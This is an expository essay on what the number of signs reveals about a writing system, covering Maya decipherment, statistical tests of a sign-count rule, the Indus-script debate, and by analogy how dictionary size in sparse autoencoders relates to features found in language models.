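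The claim about the 240 short-lived signs has a related weakness. Epigraphers need to see a sign in several words to establish that it stands for a syllable, so a syllable sign that survives in only one or two texts would probably still be unread. The script also looks smaller at any given date than it was, since a sign that scribes knew for centuries may survive in only one inscription. The true maximum may therefore have been somewhat above 400. But rarity probably doesn't explain everything, since at least forty or so syllable signs stayed in use from the earliest texts to the latest books, and Grube found few additions to the syllabary before the seventh century.

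Two newer catalogues each contain several hundred signs, so neither gives reason to revisit the argument between Thompson and Knorozov. Martha Macri and Matthew Looper published the first, which covers the Classic inscriptions, in 2003, and a companion volume on the books followed in 2009. Both volumes group signs by appearance and give each a three-character code. Thompson's affix 110 is now 1BA, and his sign 758, a rodent, is APB. The second is a digital catalogue being built by a dictionary project that Grube directs at the University of Bonn. It separates each sign from the various shapes scribes gave it, and its total will keep changing as epigraphers merge old entries and identify new signs.

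### What three hundred signs can write

Grube puts the average number of signs in use at one time at 250 to 300. If each of the 100 or so simple syllables of Classic Mayan had one sign, 150 to 200 signs would be left for words. The twenty named days of the ritual calendar each have their own sign, which would leave 130 to 180 for all the numbers, gods, animals, plants, colours, titles, verbs, places and people that scribes wrote about.

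That is far too few signs to give every word its own logogram. Knorozov mentions that his 1955 publication gave readings for 200 words, nearly all from three books on a narrow range of subjects. A scribe who tried might run out of signs before the end of that list.

Knorozov found that Maya scribes wrote a word like *kutz*, "turkey", with two syllable signs, *ku* and *tzu*, and left the last vowel silent. A hundred syllable signs make 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs, more than enough for the 2,000 possible consonant-vowel-consonant roots. Scribes could write any such root without a logogram, so they would have used the 150 to 200 logograms out of habit, for speed or for show.

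Many syllables had a second sign, but that does not change this much. If all 100 syllables had two signs when the script was at its largest, 200 of the 400 signs would be left for words, which is still only a small part of a vocabulary.

However, a script can also write many words with few signs by combining logograms instead of spelling phonetically. With 150 logograms, it can form 150 × 150 = 22,500 pairs, which it might use to express new ideas, as Thomas Young supposed of Egyptian. The example also assumed from the start that 100 of the signs stood for syllables. The arithmetic alone shows only that Maya scribes must often have written a word with more than one sign, or used one sign for several words. People had to read some Maya words to find out that the scribes were spelling sounds.

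### How epigraphers established the mixed reading

Landa left a clue when he tried to write down a Maya "alphabet" by asking a Maya informant for the sign that went with each Spanish letter. Scholars who tried to read the books with it produced nonsense, and most gave up on it. In 1952, as UNC Libraries' *Yuri V. Knorozov (1922–1999)* explains, Knorozov proposed that Landa had listed syllables, not letters. This contradicted the accepted view that glyphs stood for words.

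Thompson's explanation of the alphabet was fairly similar. He suggested that when Landa said the name of the letter *b*, *be* in Spanish, the informant drew a footprint, the sign for a road, because the Mayan word for "road" is also *be*. Thompson concluded that Landa had misunderstood the script, but on this account the informant could easily choose a sign by its sound.

Knorozov tested his proposal on words written above pictures of animals. In the Dresden Codex, one of the surviving books, a glyph made up of two signs appears above several dogs. The second sign is Landa's *l*, and one Mayan word for "dog" is *tzul*, so the first sign should be *tzu*. The glyph above pictures of turkeys consists of Landa's *cu*, pronounced *ku*, followed by the *tzu* from the dog glyph. Together they give *ku-tzu*, and the Mayan word for "turkey" is *kutz*.

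The turkey reading is better evidence than the dog reading. Knorozov chose the value *tzu* so that the first glyph would read as "dog", but by the second glyph his values were already fixed and could easily have produced a meaningless sequence of sounds. He could also check the result, because the language had survived. Penn Museum's *Maya Hieroglyphs* points out that more than a million people still spoke it natively, and that it had a large literature written in European letters in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

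Thompson attacked Knorozov's reading of the dog glyph as *tzul*. The usual Yucatec word for "dog" is *pek*, and *tzul* appears in only two rather late vocabularies. Thompson thought the Maya had probably adopted *tzul* for the unfamiliar dogs that the Spanish brought. If so, no scribe would have written it before the conquest, and the glyph should be read *pek*. He felt partly responsible for the reading, because he believed Knorozov had taken the word from a list in Thompson's 1950 book.

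This is a reasonable objection to one word, but it doesn't explain why the dog glyph ends in Landa's *l*, or why its first sign turns up in the turkey glyph where the word for "turkey" has a *tz*. On Thompson's view both are coincidences. Knorozov had other readings that depended on one another in the same way. In one, Landa's sign for *ku*, written twice, appears beside a picture of a quetzal, which is *kuk* in the spelling Knorozov used. A critic would have to explain away all of these readings, and each new word that worked made this harder.

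An early computer study gave less independent support to earlier readings than it seemed to. In 1960 and 1961 mathematicians in Novosibirsk used a computer to read passages from two of the books, and they published 64 words written with 87 signs. Knorozov reports that their readings agreed almost perfectly with earlier ones, which he says could not be chance. He also reports that the study contained many errors, many of which had already appeared in earlier publications. Independent studies should often agree where they are right, but they are less likely to share mistakes. The shared errors suggest that the mathematicians relied on many of the same assumptions as the earlier work.

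The best evidence for a mixed script comes from words that scribes wrote both with word signs and with syllable signs. For centuries they wrote *wits*, "mountain", with a single word sign, but a monument at Pusilhá from about AD 647 spells it with two syllable signs, *wi-tsi*. *Otot*, "house", first appears in syllables on a throne at Palenque from 652. Scribes usually wrote *k'aba*, "name", with a word sign too, but a lintel at Piedras Negras from about 667 has *k'a-ba*. In the same period, scribes also began to add syllable signs to many word signs as a reminder of the pronunciation, much as Egyptian scribes did with the sign for "good".

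These substitutions are evidence against both a purely logographic and a purely syllabic script. In a purely logographic script, scribes would have no reason to replace the sign for "mountain" with a pair of signs that also appear separately in unrelated words, and a purely syllabic script would have no single sign for "mountain" to replace.

Epigraphers could be sure that the Maya script was mixed while they still disagreed about many individual signs. In *Ten Phonetic Syllables* (1987), Stuart argued for ten new or recent readings and described knowledge of the syllabary as far from complete. A few dozen words that scribes spelled both with word signs and with syllable signs are enough to show that a script is mixed, but epigraphers have to establish the value of each remaining sign separately.

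## How often the sign count gives the right answer

In the Maya case, the number of signs suggested a mixed script before epigraphers could prove it from spellings. One success is weak support for a rule, but one can also test the forty-and-a-hundred rule on scripts that people can already read. One can count a script's signs, apply the rule as if the script were undeciphered, and compare the answer with how the script works.

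### Fifteen scripts

The rule classifies scripts with more than "a few hundred" signs as mixed, so testing it requires an exact number. If the boundary is set at 300, the rule doesn't classify scripts with between 100 and 300 signs. It also can't separate alphabets from abjads, because both usually have between 20 and 40 signs, so either type counts as a right answer below 40.

Most of the sizes in the table come from two lists. Chang, Plaut and Perfetti, in *Visual complexity in orthographic learning*, collected the characters of 131 orthographies to study how hard they are to learn. *Writing and Civilization From Ancient Worlds to Modernity* (2025), Zender's lecture course guide, has his version of Coe's and Gelb's chart. The figure for Ugaritic comes from *Rediscovering the Alphabet* (2014), and the one for Hittite from a 1989 sign list cited in *A Recursive Encoding for Cuneiform Signs*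 (2024).

| Script | Distinct signs | Actual type | Type by the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 22 | abjad | alphabet or abjad | right |
| Greek | 24 | alphabet | alphabet or abjad | right |
| Korean, basic letters | 24 | alphabet | alphabet or abjad | right |
| Ugaritic | 30 | abjad | alphabet or abjad | right |
| Old Persian | 36 | syllabary | alphabet or abjad | wrong |
| Avestan | 54 | alphabet | syllabary | wrong |
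| Cypriot | 55 | syllabary | syllabary | right |
| Cherokee | 85 | syllabary | syllabary | right |
| Linear B, syllable signs | 87 | syllabary | syllabary | right |
| Vai | 208 | syllabary | none | gap |
| Ethiopic | 234 | abugida | none | gap |
| Hittite cuneiform | 375 | mixed | mixed | right |
| Sumerian cuneiform | over 600 | mixed | mixed | right |
| Modern Yi | over 800 | syllabary | mixed | wrong |
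| Chinese | 2,707 | mixed | mixed | right |

The rule classifies ten scripts correctly and three incorrectly, and two fall in the gap. The two lists give different sizes for some scripts, but the differences do not affect the score. For example, Zender's chart gives Chinese 50,000 characters, and Chang and colleagues give Linear B 71 signs and Hebrew 32.

The choice of scripts affects the result much more. Zender's chart also has fifteen entries, and the rule gives the right answer for all of them except Old Persian. The chart leaves out Avestan, Vai, Ethiopic and Yi, which account for the other four failures in the table above. Scholars derived the rule from charts of this kind, so it should do well on their entries. The table above has the opposite bias, because it includes several scripts known to be awkward.

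### A larger sample

The full list from Chang and colleagues is less selective. Sorting its 131 orthographies by size and type gives these totals:

| Distinct signs | Alphabets and abjads | Abugidas | Syllabaries | Mixed scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 61 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 9 | 0 |
| 101 to 299 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 300 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All sizes | 76 | 41 | 11 | 3 |

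The rule does not cover abugidas. Of the 90 orthographies that are not abugidas, it classifies 73 (81%) correctly and 14 incorrectly, and three fall in the gap. Ten of the 14 errors are alphabets or abjads with 40 to 46 signs. The smallest syllabary on the list has 48, so moving the lower boundary from 40 to 47 would correct all ten. But that would fit the rule to this list, and it would not help with Old Persian, which the list omits.

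A decipherer needs to infer a script's type from its number of signs, and the rule is much less reliable for that. Nine of the 11 syllabaries have between 40 and 100 signs, as the rule predicts, but only nine of the 52 orthographies in that range are syllabaries. Most of the others are abugidas. The rule is far more dependable below 40 signs, where 61 of 68 orthographies are alphabets or abjads.

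Many of these successes are not independent. English, French, German, Dutch and Portuguese each count as an alphabet with 26 letters, although all five use the Latin script. *Graphic complexity in writing systems* (Miton and Morin, 2021) avoids this by counting scripts instead of orthographies. Of its 133 scripts, 124 have fewer than 200 characters. Only four of the 133 are logosyllabic, so at least five of the nine larger scripts must be of some other type.

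The collection is a poor test of Zender's claim that large scripts are "uniformly" mixed, although it seems to contradict it. A limit of 200 is lower than "a few hundred", and the collection contains neither Maya nor Sumerian. Both samples consist mostly of modern scripts or scripts that computers can display, whereas mixed scripts were common in the ancient world.

### Why the rule succeeds or fails

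Counting signs was especially useful for Ugaritic. The script has about 30 signs, less than a tenth of the Hittite total and too few for most syllabaries, so the three decipherers had good reason to look for single sounds. Its appearance would have led a scholar to class it with Akkadian and Hittite, which scribes also wrote by pressing wedges into clay, but whose scripts have hundreds of signs for syllables and words. The decipherers could not infer from the count that the script mostly left out vowels, which they had assumed from the start.

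The same reasoning would have misled them about Old Persian, another script made of wedges. The reasoning assumes that a syllabary has a sign for every simple syllable of its language. Old Persian has 22 consonants and three vowels, so a complete syllabary would need 22 × 3 + 3 = 69 signs. The script has only 36, because most consonants have a single sign that is used before any vowel.

Counting signs errs in the opposite direction for modern Yi, making a syllabary look like a script of word signs. Yi has separate signs for syllables that differ only in tone. With about 43 initial consonants, ten vowels and three tones that get their own signs, 43 × 10 × 3 = 1,290 combinations are possible, and the language uses more than 800 of them. *The Numbers in Various Writing Systems* puts the range for syllabaries at a few dozen to about a thousand signs, depending on the language's syllables. Counting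 signs per word would not expose the mistake either, since many Yi words have only one or two syllables and so take one or two signs, much as they would in a script of word signs.

The result for Korean depends on what one counts. Writers arrange the letters of each syllable in a square block that looks like a Chinese character. The alphabet has 24 basic letters, or 40 if one includes the doubled consonants and combined vowels, as Chang and colleagues do. A block contains one of 19 initial consonants, one of 21 vowels, and either one of 27 final consonants or consonant groups or no final, which allows 19 × 21 × 28 = 11,172 blocks. By the rule, the script is an alphabet if one counts 24 letters, a small syllabary if one counts 40, and a mixed script if one counts blocks.

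*Writing and Civilization From Ancient Worlds to Modernity* argues that uncertainty about which shapes are distinct matters only in scripts that already have many signs, where it cannot change the type of script identified. Korean is a counterexample, and so is Rongorongo, for which scholars' totals run from 52 to about 600. A careful observer would probably notice that Korean blocks are built from a few dozen parts in regular positions, but would have to work this out from the structure of the signs before counting them.

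Scholars had to make a similar decision about Linear B. Besides the 87 syllable signs, its scribes used more than a hundred signs for goods such as horses and tripods. Counting both groups together would put the script in the gap. Scholars could separate the two groups before they could read either. The signs for goods usually stand alone beside a numeral, and many are recognisable pictures, while the syllable signs appear in groups. Maya scribes put word signs and syllable signs together in the same blocks, so nobody could have sorted them this way.

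### From a count to odds

A rule with fixed boundaries treats 41 signs and 85 signs as equally good evidence for a syllabary. It is better to ask how much more common a particular count is in one type of script than in another. If *A* and *B* are two types, then

odds of *A* against *B* after the count = odds before the count × (share of *A* scripts with such a count / share of *B* scripts with such a count)

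Suppose an unread script has about 85 signs. In the list from Chang and colleagues, four of the 11 syllabaries and one of the 76 alphabets and abjads have between 75 and 95 signs. A count in that range is therefore about 28 times as common among the syllabaries, since (4/11) / (1/76) is about 28. If the script was equally likely to be a syllabary or an alphabet or abjad before the count, it is about 28 times as likely to be a syllabary after it.

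The starting odds matter too. Alphabets and abjads outnumber syllabaries 76 to 11 on this list, and someone who began with those odds would end with only four to one in favour of a syllabary. The ratio of 28 also depends on a single alphabet, the Pollard script of south-western China, which has 85 signs. A second alphabet of that size would halve the ratio. Four of the 41 abugidas also have between 75 and 95 signs, so a count in that range favours a syllabary over an abugida by less than four to one.

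An uncertain count weakens the argument if the possible range includes sizes that are common among alphabets. If the scholar knows only that the total is between 40 and 100, the ratio falls from 28 to (9/11) / (14/76), or about 4.4. A range of 60 to 110 would not weaken the argument, because the Pollard script is still the only alphabet in it. The number of disputed mergers therefore matters less than whether they could bring the total down to the forties.

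A count near 300 is harder to interpret because so few known scripts are that size. The list has only three mixed scripts, and two of them are forms of Chinese. Adding the other sources gives six mixed scripts (Chinese, Japanese kanji, Egyptian, Sumerian, Maya and Hittite) and, with Old Persian and Yi, 13 syllabaries. Only one mixed script, Hittite, and one syllabary, Vai, have between 200 and 400 signs. A count in that range is therefore about 2.2 times as likely for a mixed script as for a syllabary, a ratio of (1/6) / (1/13). If the true total could be as low as 150, the range also includes the syllabary for Carrier, a language of western Canada. The ratio then falls to about 1.1, and the count barely helps to distinguish the two types.

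A count of 300 signs is strong evidence against an alphabet, since none of the 76 alphabets and abjads has more than 166. But a scholar who concludes from that count that a script is mixed is relying mostly on other knowledge. *What Type of Writing Does the Indus Script Represent* relies on such knowledge when it argues from the script's age. The other major scripts of the third millennium BC were mixed, so the Indus script is more likely to be mixed even before anyone counts its signs.

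Vai is a reason not to make those odds too extreme. According to the Max Planck Society's *The Vai Script*, illiterate people in Liberia developed this syllabary of about 200 signs from the 1830s. Unlike the first scribes, they lived in a world where writing was already familiar, but their script shows that a new one need not begin with signs for words.

### What no count can show

The number of signs does not identify the language, as the five languages written with 26 Latin letters show. It also does not reveal what sound a sign stands for, such as the vowel *a* for the Cherokee sign that looks like a Latin D. It does not show which signs are logograms or how many there are, since a script with 375 signs could have a hundred syllable signs or two hundred.

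A count also cannot show that the signs are writing. It would classify Raghavendra's artificial seal texts as a mixed script, and it can do the same with real emblems, as researchers found when they compared the Indus signs with Scottish coats of arms.

### Whether the Indus signs are writing

In *The Collapse of the Indus-Script Thesis* (2004), Farmer, Sproat and Witzel argued that the Indus signs did not record speech. They began with how short the inscriptions are. Some 4,000 to 5,000 objects carry Indus signs, but fewer than one in a hundred has ten or more, and the longest text on a single surface has 17. Linear Elamite, a script used briefly in neighbouring Iran, survives in only about 21 inscriptions, but most of them are longer than any Indus text.

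The surviving Indus texts are short, and the usual explanation is that scribes wrote longer ones on cloth, bark or palm leaves, which have rotted away. Farmer and colleagues reply that every other ancient society known to have written on perishable materials also left long texts on stone, pottery or other durable goods. This is a good argument against a lost Indus literature, but a weaker one against the possibility that people used the script only for short labels, since that would leave the kind of texts that survive.

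They also compared how many different signs appear in samples of several systems. The heraldic sample uses heralds' formal terms for describing a coat of arms.

| Sample | Sign occurrences | Distinct signs |
|---|---|---|
| Indus texts | 13,372 | 417 |
| Four Egyptian texts | 14,354 | 546 |
| Six Sumerian texts | 10,298 | 727 |
| Chinese newspaper stories | 13,000 | 1,312 |
| Scottish coats of arms | 18,300 | 838 |

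Scottish heraldry would count as a mixed script under the rule. Its frequencies are also close to those of the Indus signs and Egyptian hieroglyphs, with a few very common items and many rare ones. Farmer and colleagues therefore accept that the total number of signs and their overall frequencies cannot distinguish a mixed script from a set of emblems, though they think these figures can rule out a script like Chinese.

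Their main statistical argument is that common Indus signs seldom repeat within a single inscription, whereas scribes who spell words by sound need the same common signs again and again. Of the 20 most common Indus signs, five never occur twice in any inscription, and another five do so in only one inscription each. The longest inscription contains ten of the 18 most common signs, each only once.

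A rough calculation suggests that the shortness of the texts does not explain why repeats are so rare. The eight most common signs make up 31% of all occurrences and the top twenty more than 50%, so the other twelve average at least 1.6% each. A text of five signs has ten pairs of positions. If signs fell at random, a sign with a share of 1.6% would occur twice in about 2,905 × 10 × 0.016² = 7 of the 2,905 inscriptions in Mahadevan's concordance. It is therefore peculiar that ten of the top twenty signs repeat in at most one inscription each.

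The low repetition of signs in Indus inscriptions shows that the signs were not placed at random, but it does not show that they were not writing, as Farmer and colleagues argue. A seal that gives a name, a title and an office would have fixed places for certain signs, and a title would normally appear once. Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that seals and name lists in known scripts have such signs, but object that repetition is low in every kind of Indus inscription. The strength of this objection depends on how varied the inscriptions are. *Writing and Civilization From Ancient Worlds to Modernity* holds that probably all of them give only the names and titles of their owners.

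Rajesh Rao and colleagues replied in the journal *Science* in April 2009 with a measure called conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the next sign given the current one. It would be zero if each sign always had the same successor, and log₂ 417, or about 8.7 bits, if each of 417 signs were equally likely to come next. The Indus texts fell between these extremes, close to the languages in the comparison.

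Richard Sproat, one of the three sceptics, objected in 2010 that this comparison could not support the conclusion. The rigid and random sets were computer-generated extremes, and almost any real symbol system would fall between them. Rao's group had estimated how often writing has middling entropy but not how often other symbol systems do, and the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of these two frequencies. If emblems usually have middling entropy too, the ratio is close to one, and middling entropy is only weak evidence that a set of symbols is writing.

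Rao's side has since described the result more cautiously. *The Indus Script and Economics* (2018) reports that longer sequences of Indus signs also have about as much flexibility as sequences in known scripts, but says this does not prove the signs are a full writing system. In a comparison published in 2014, Sproat found that entropy was poor at separating writing from real non-linguistic systems. A measure of repetition did better, and it grouped the Indus signs with the non-linguistic systems. This supports the sceptics, but short formulaic texts could score the same way even if they were writing.

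*Network analysis of a corpus of undeciphered Indus civilization inscriptions* (2010) looked for rules of order and found evidence of syntactic organisation. Its case for a logosyllabic script begins by eliminating alphabets of about 25 letters, syllabaries of about 100 signs and a Chinese-style script of more than 50,000. Like Thompson's list of options for Maya, this list is incomplete, because it leaves out large syllabaries such as Yi and systems that are not writing. Finding rules of order does not exclude those non-writing systems, since heraldry has such rules and, as Farmer and colleagues point out, so do motorway signs with several icons.

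The two sides have not agreed since. *$10,000 Prize Announced by Farmer, Sproat, and Witzel* describes the prize the sceptics have offered for one genuine Indus inscription of at least fifty signs that looks like the product of a true script. In March 2025 Farmer still rejected the idea of an Indus script and called the Tamil politician M. K. Stalin's separate million-dollar prize for a decipherment "safely unwinnable". On the present evidence, long texts in an Indus script look very unlikely. A limited system that recorded names and titles remains possible, but the statistics so far cannot distinguish it well from a set of emblems.

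### Evidence that complements a count

Where scribes marked word divisions, average word length is an easy check on the sign count. A script with 50 signs and an average of three signs per word is more likely to be a syllabary than one with 50 signs and an average of six. The check can mislead, as it does for Old Persian, which takes seven signs to write the name Xerxes. Its long words wrongly suggest an alphabet, as does its total of 36 signs.

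The positions of signs can help where the sign count is ambiguous. In a syllabary of simple syllables, a vowel in the middle of a word is usually part of a consonant-vowel sign, so signs for vowels alone are most common at the beginnings of words. In an alphabet, vowel letters are common throughout words. A scholar with 54 signs could use this difference to distinguish an alphabet like Avestan from a syllabary like Cypriot before knowing any sounds.

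Variant forms of a word are even better evidence of the type of script. The American scholar Alice Kober found groups of Linear B words that began alike but had different endings. One group, which scholars can now read, contains *pa-i-to*, the town of Phaistos, and *pa-i-ti-jo*, "man of Phaistos". An alphabet would keep the letter *t* in both words and change only what follows. In Linear B the sign *to* changes to *ti*, because each sign includes both the last consonant of the stem and the first vowel of the ending. Kober could infer from this pattern that the two signs shared a consonant, without knowing which one.

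All this evidence concerns the structure of the script. To work out the sounds of the signs, a decipherer needs a link to something already known. The best link is a bilingual text, but Zender also describes what Peter Daniels, a historian of writing, calls a "virtual bilingual", a text whose content a decipherer can guess from other sources. The German schoolteacher Georg Friedrich Grotefend had no translation of the Old Persian inscriptions at Persepolis. He assumed that they named Darius, his father Hystaspes and his son Xerxes, with their titles, and looked for a pattern of signs that would fit the family. He made progress even though the sign count suggested the wrong type of script.

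The method is risky, and Daniels thinks a badly chosen virtual bilingual is the most common reason decipherments fail. Even good early work may need correction. Scholars began deciphering Anatolian hieroglyphs, a mixed script of some 500 signs, without a bilingual. The one Bossert published in the 1940s and 1950s confirmed the general approach, but specialists then had to revise many of the sound values and even their view of which language the script represented.

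None of these checks is much use for the Indus signs, because the texts are too short to show many variant forms, nobody knows where words begin and end, and no bilingual text has been found. But Indus merchants traded with Mesopotamia, where scribes kept detailed records in cuneiform. A seal or tablet that gave the same name in both systems would be better evidence about the Indus signs than any more precise count of them.

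## What the dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder measures

The scribes who used a script determined how many signs it had, and decipherers try to find out that number. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary lists recurring parts of a neural network's activity, and researchers choose its size before training. The size therefore can't be evidence about the network in the way that 30 signs were evidence about Ugaritic. Researchers can get evidence about the network by choosing a different size and seeing how the entries change.

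### Why researchers look for features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Trying to understand the model by working out what each neuron responds to often fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

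A likely explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A layer with 512 neurons has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Each feature can therefore have its own direction, which is a particular mixture of neurons, with some interference between features.

A single number can carry two features if feature A makes it positive and feature B makes it negative. A value of 0.8 then means that A is present at strength 0.8, and −0.5 means B at strength 0.5. If both are present at those strengths, they partly cancel to give 0.3, which looks like a weak A. But if each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, they occur together in only one in 10,000. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that as two such features become rarer, a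 method that treats positive and negative values separately can recover both almost perfectly. A purely linear method always misses at least half of the variation in each.

If superposition is common, looking at single neurons will miss most features. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a feature, represented by a direction, that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. The neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part.

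### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to find such directions from the activations alone. It takes a layer's activations, *x*, and rewrites them using *N* features, where *N* is the dictionary size. Each feature *i* has a direction *dᵢ* of length 1. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates how strongly each feature is present:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

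Here *wᵢ* is a list of weights, *cᵢ* is a single number, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its value and adds them up, along with a constant *b*:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N

Training adjusts the weights and directions to make this total as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstructed ones. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero on any token, and the analyst chooses its weight, λ. A newer variant, TopK, replaces this penalty by keeping only the *k* largest values for each token.

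Suppose a network's activations are two numbers. Anything blue adds 1 to the first and anything square adds 1 to the second, so a blue square gives (1, 1). With a dictionary size of two, the autoencoder can learn the directions (1, 0) for "blue" and (0, 1) for "square". It then reconstructs a blue square exactly, with both features at 1, so if λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2.

With a dictionary size of three, the autoencoder can add the direction (0.71, 0.71) for "blue square". This feature alone reconstructs (1, 1) with an activation of about 1.41, so the loss falls to 0.14. To reach this lower loss, the encoder has to switch "blue" and "square" off whenever the new feature is on, for example by calculating "blue" as ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The network has not changed, and the third feature adds no information that the first two lacked. The autoencoder has three features because the analyst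 set the dictionary size to three and the extra feature lowered the loss.

If a network distinguishes three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary could likewise have six features, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger dictionary could have nine, one for each combination. The small dictionary resembles a list of Devanagari's consonants and vowel marks, and the larger one resembles a list of their combinations.

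### Feature splitting and unused features

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. In the dictionary of 512 features, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 4,096 had three such features, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

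The three features respond mainly to letters, to digits, and to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Distinguishing letters from digits is useful to the network because the software that splits its text into tokens usually joins neighbouring digits into one token. After a token made of digits, the next token is therefore unlikely to start with another digit, and the digit feature makes digits less likely as the next token. The larger dictionary had thus found a real difference in what the network does. But the splits did not form a simple tree, since features from a smaller dictionary sometimes also merged in a larger one.

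Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries approximate coarsely. They also acknowledged that under some theories the "correct number of features" might not be meaningful.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) used the method on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries and counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

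| Dictionary size | Dead features | Features in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The number of features in use shows no sign of levelling off as the dictionary grows, though it looks like a better measure than dictionary size because the analyst does not set it directly. It grows roughly as the dictionary size to the power 0.7, both from the first dictionary to the second and from the second to the third. As a text gets longer, the number of distinct letters soon stops growing, while the number of distinct words follows a similar power law. Three rounded percentages are not enough to establish such a law for features.

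The number of features in use depends partly on how researchers train the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training would leave fewer dead features, and researchers have several ways of reviving them. A dead feature therefore does not show that the network contains no further features.

The larger dictionaries contained more detail. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger two also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

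Whether a concept got its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. In a dictionary with N features in use, a concept had an even chance of having a feature if it appeared about once in N tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million features in use, so the concept had to appear about once in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues infer that a dictionary would need about a billion features in use to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

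Claude could name every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The rewritten activations may still represent the other boroughs through combinations of features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Similarly, a scribe using a mixed script could spell out a word that had no logogram. The number of features is therefore a poor guide to how many concepts the network can represent.

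### Whether the features are canonical

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). A count of features would be most informative about a network if the features were canonical. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity mainly on GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, using eight dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

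Every doubling of the dictionary reduced the reconstruction error, by 18% the first time and 6% the last. Because the error was still falling, even the largest dictionary was probably incomplete.

Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one to see what the extra features contributed. They compared feature directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the dictionary of 768. Adding such features usually improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, which suggests that they carried information it lacked. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The other 879 mostly represented the same information as the smaller dictionary's 768 features. At these small sizes, doubling the dictionary therefore mostly added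 features for new information and only partly split existing features into narrower ones.

Leask and colleagues tested whether the features in one of the large dictionaries were atomic by training a second autoencoder to rewrite each of its 49,152 directions as a sum of about four directions from a list of 2,304. The second autoencoder rewrote a feature for Albert Einstein as a combination of directions for science, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. A language model shown descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

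This is good evidence that the features have meaningful parts, but weaker evidence that they aren't units. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts leave out much of each feature. A unit can also have meaningful parts. The Chinese character for "elder sister" contains the character for "woman", but readers still use it as one sign. Showing that "Einstein" is only a combination would require evidence that the network handles the parts separately, which the geometry of the directions does not provide.

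### Agreement between training runs

Researchers can test uniqueness by training the same autoencoder twice on the same data, changing only its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this with several language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the features of the two runs once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction, each time making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

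For Pythia 160M, a small research model, two dictionaries of 32,768 features had only 42% of their features in common. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features had 30% in common. The share of common features was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

The first result means that two runs on Pythia found about 52,000 different features between them, though each dictionary could hold only 32,768. With nine runs, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight, which makes more than 100,000 features that appeared only once. Some of these surely fell just below the 0.7 limit for a match, but many had clear descriptions. If nine epigraphers studied the same inscriptions and produced sign lists that differed this much, nobody would use the length of one list to infer the script type.

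A larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), found more agreement between runs and partly explained the remaining disagreement. The team trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The average is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the two studies used different models and layers, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

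The unstable features matter less to the network. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. They were also active less often, and more of them responded to surface details such as fragments of words. But the unstable features of different runs lay in roughly the same region of the activation space, so they were not simply noise.

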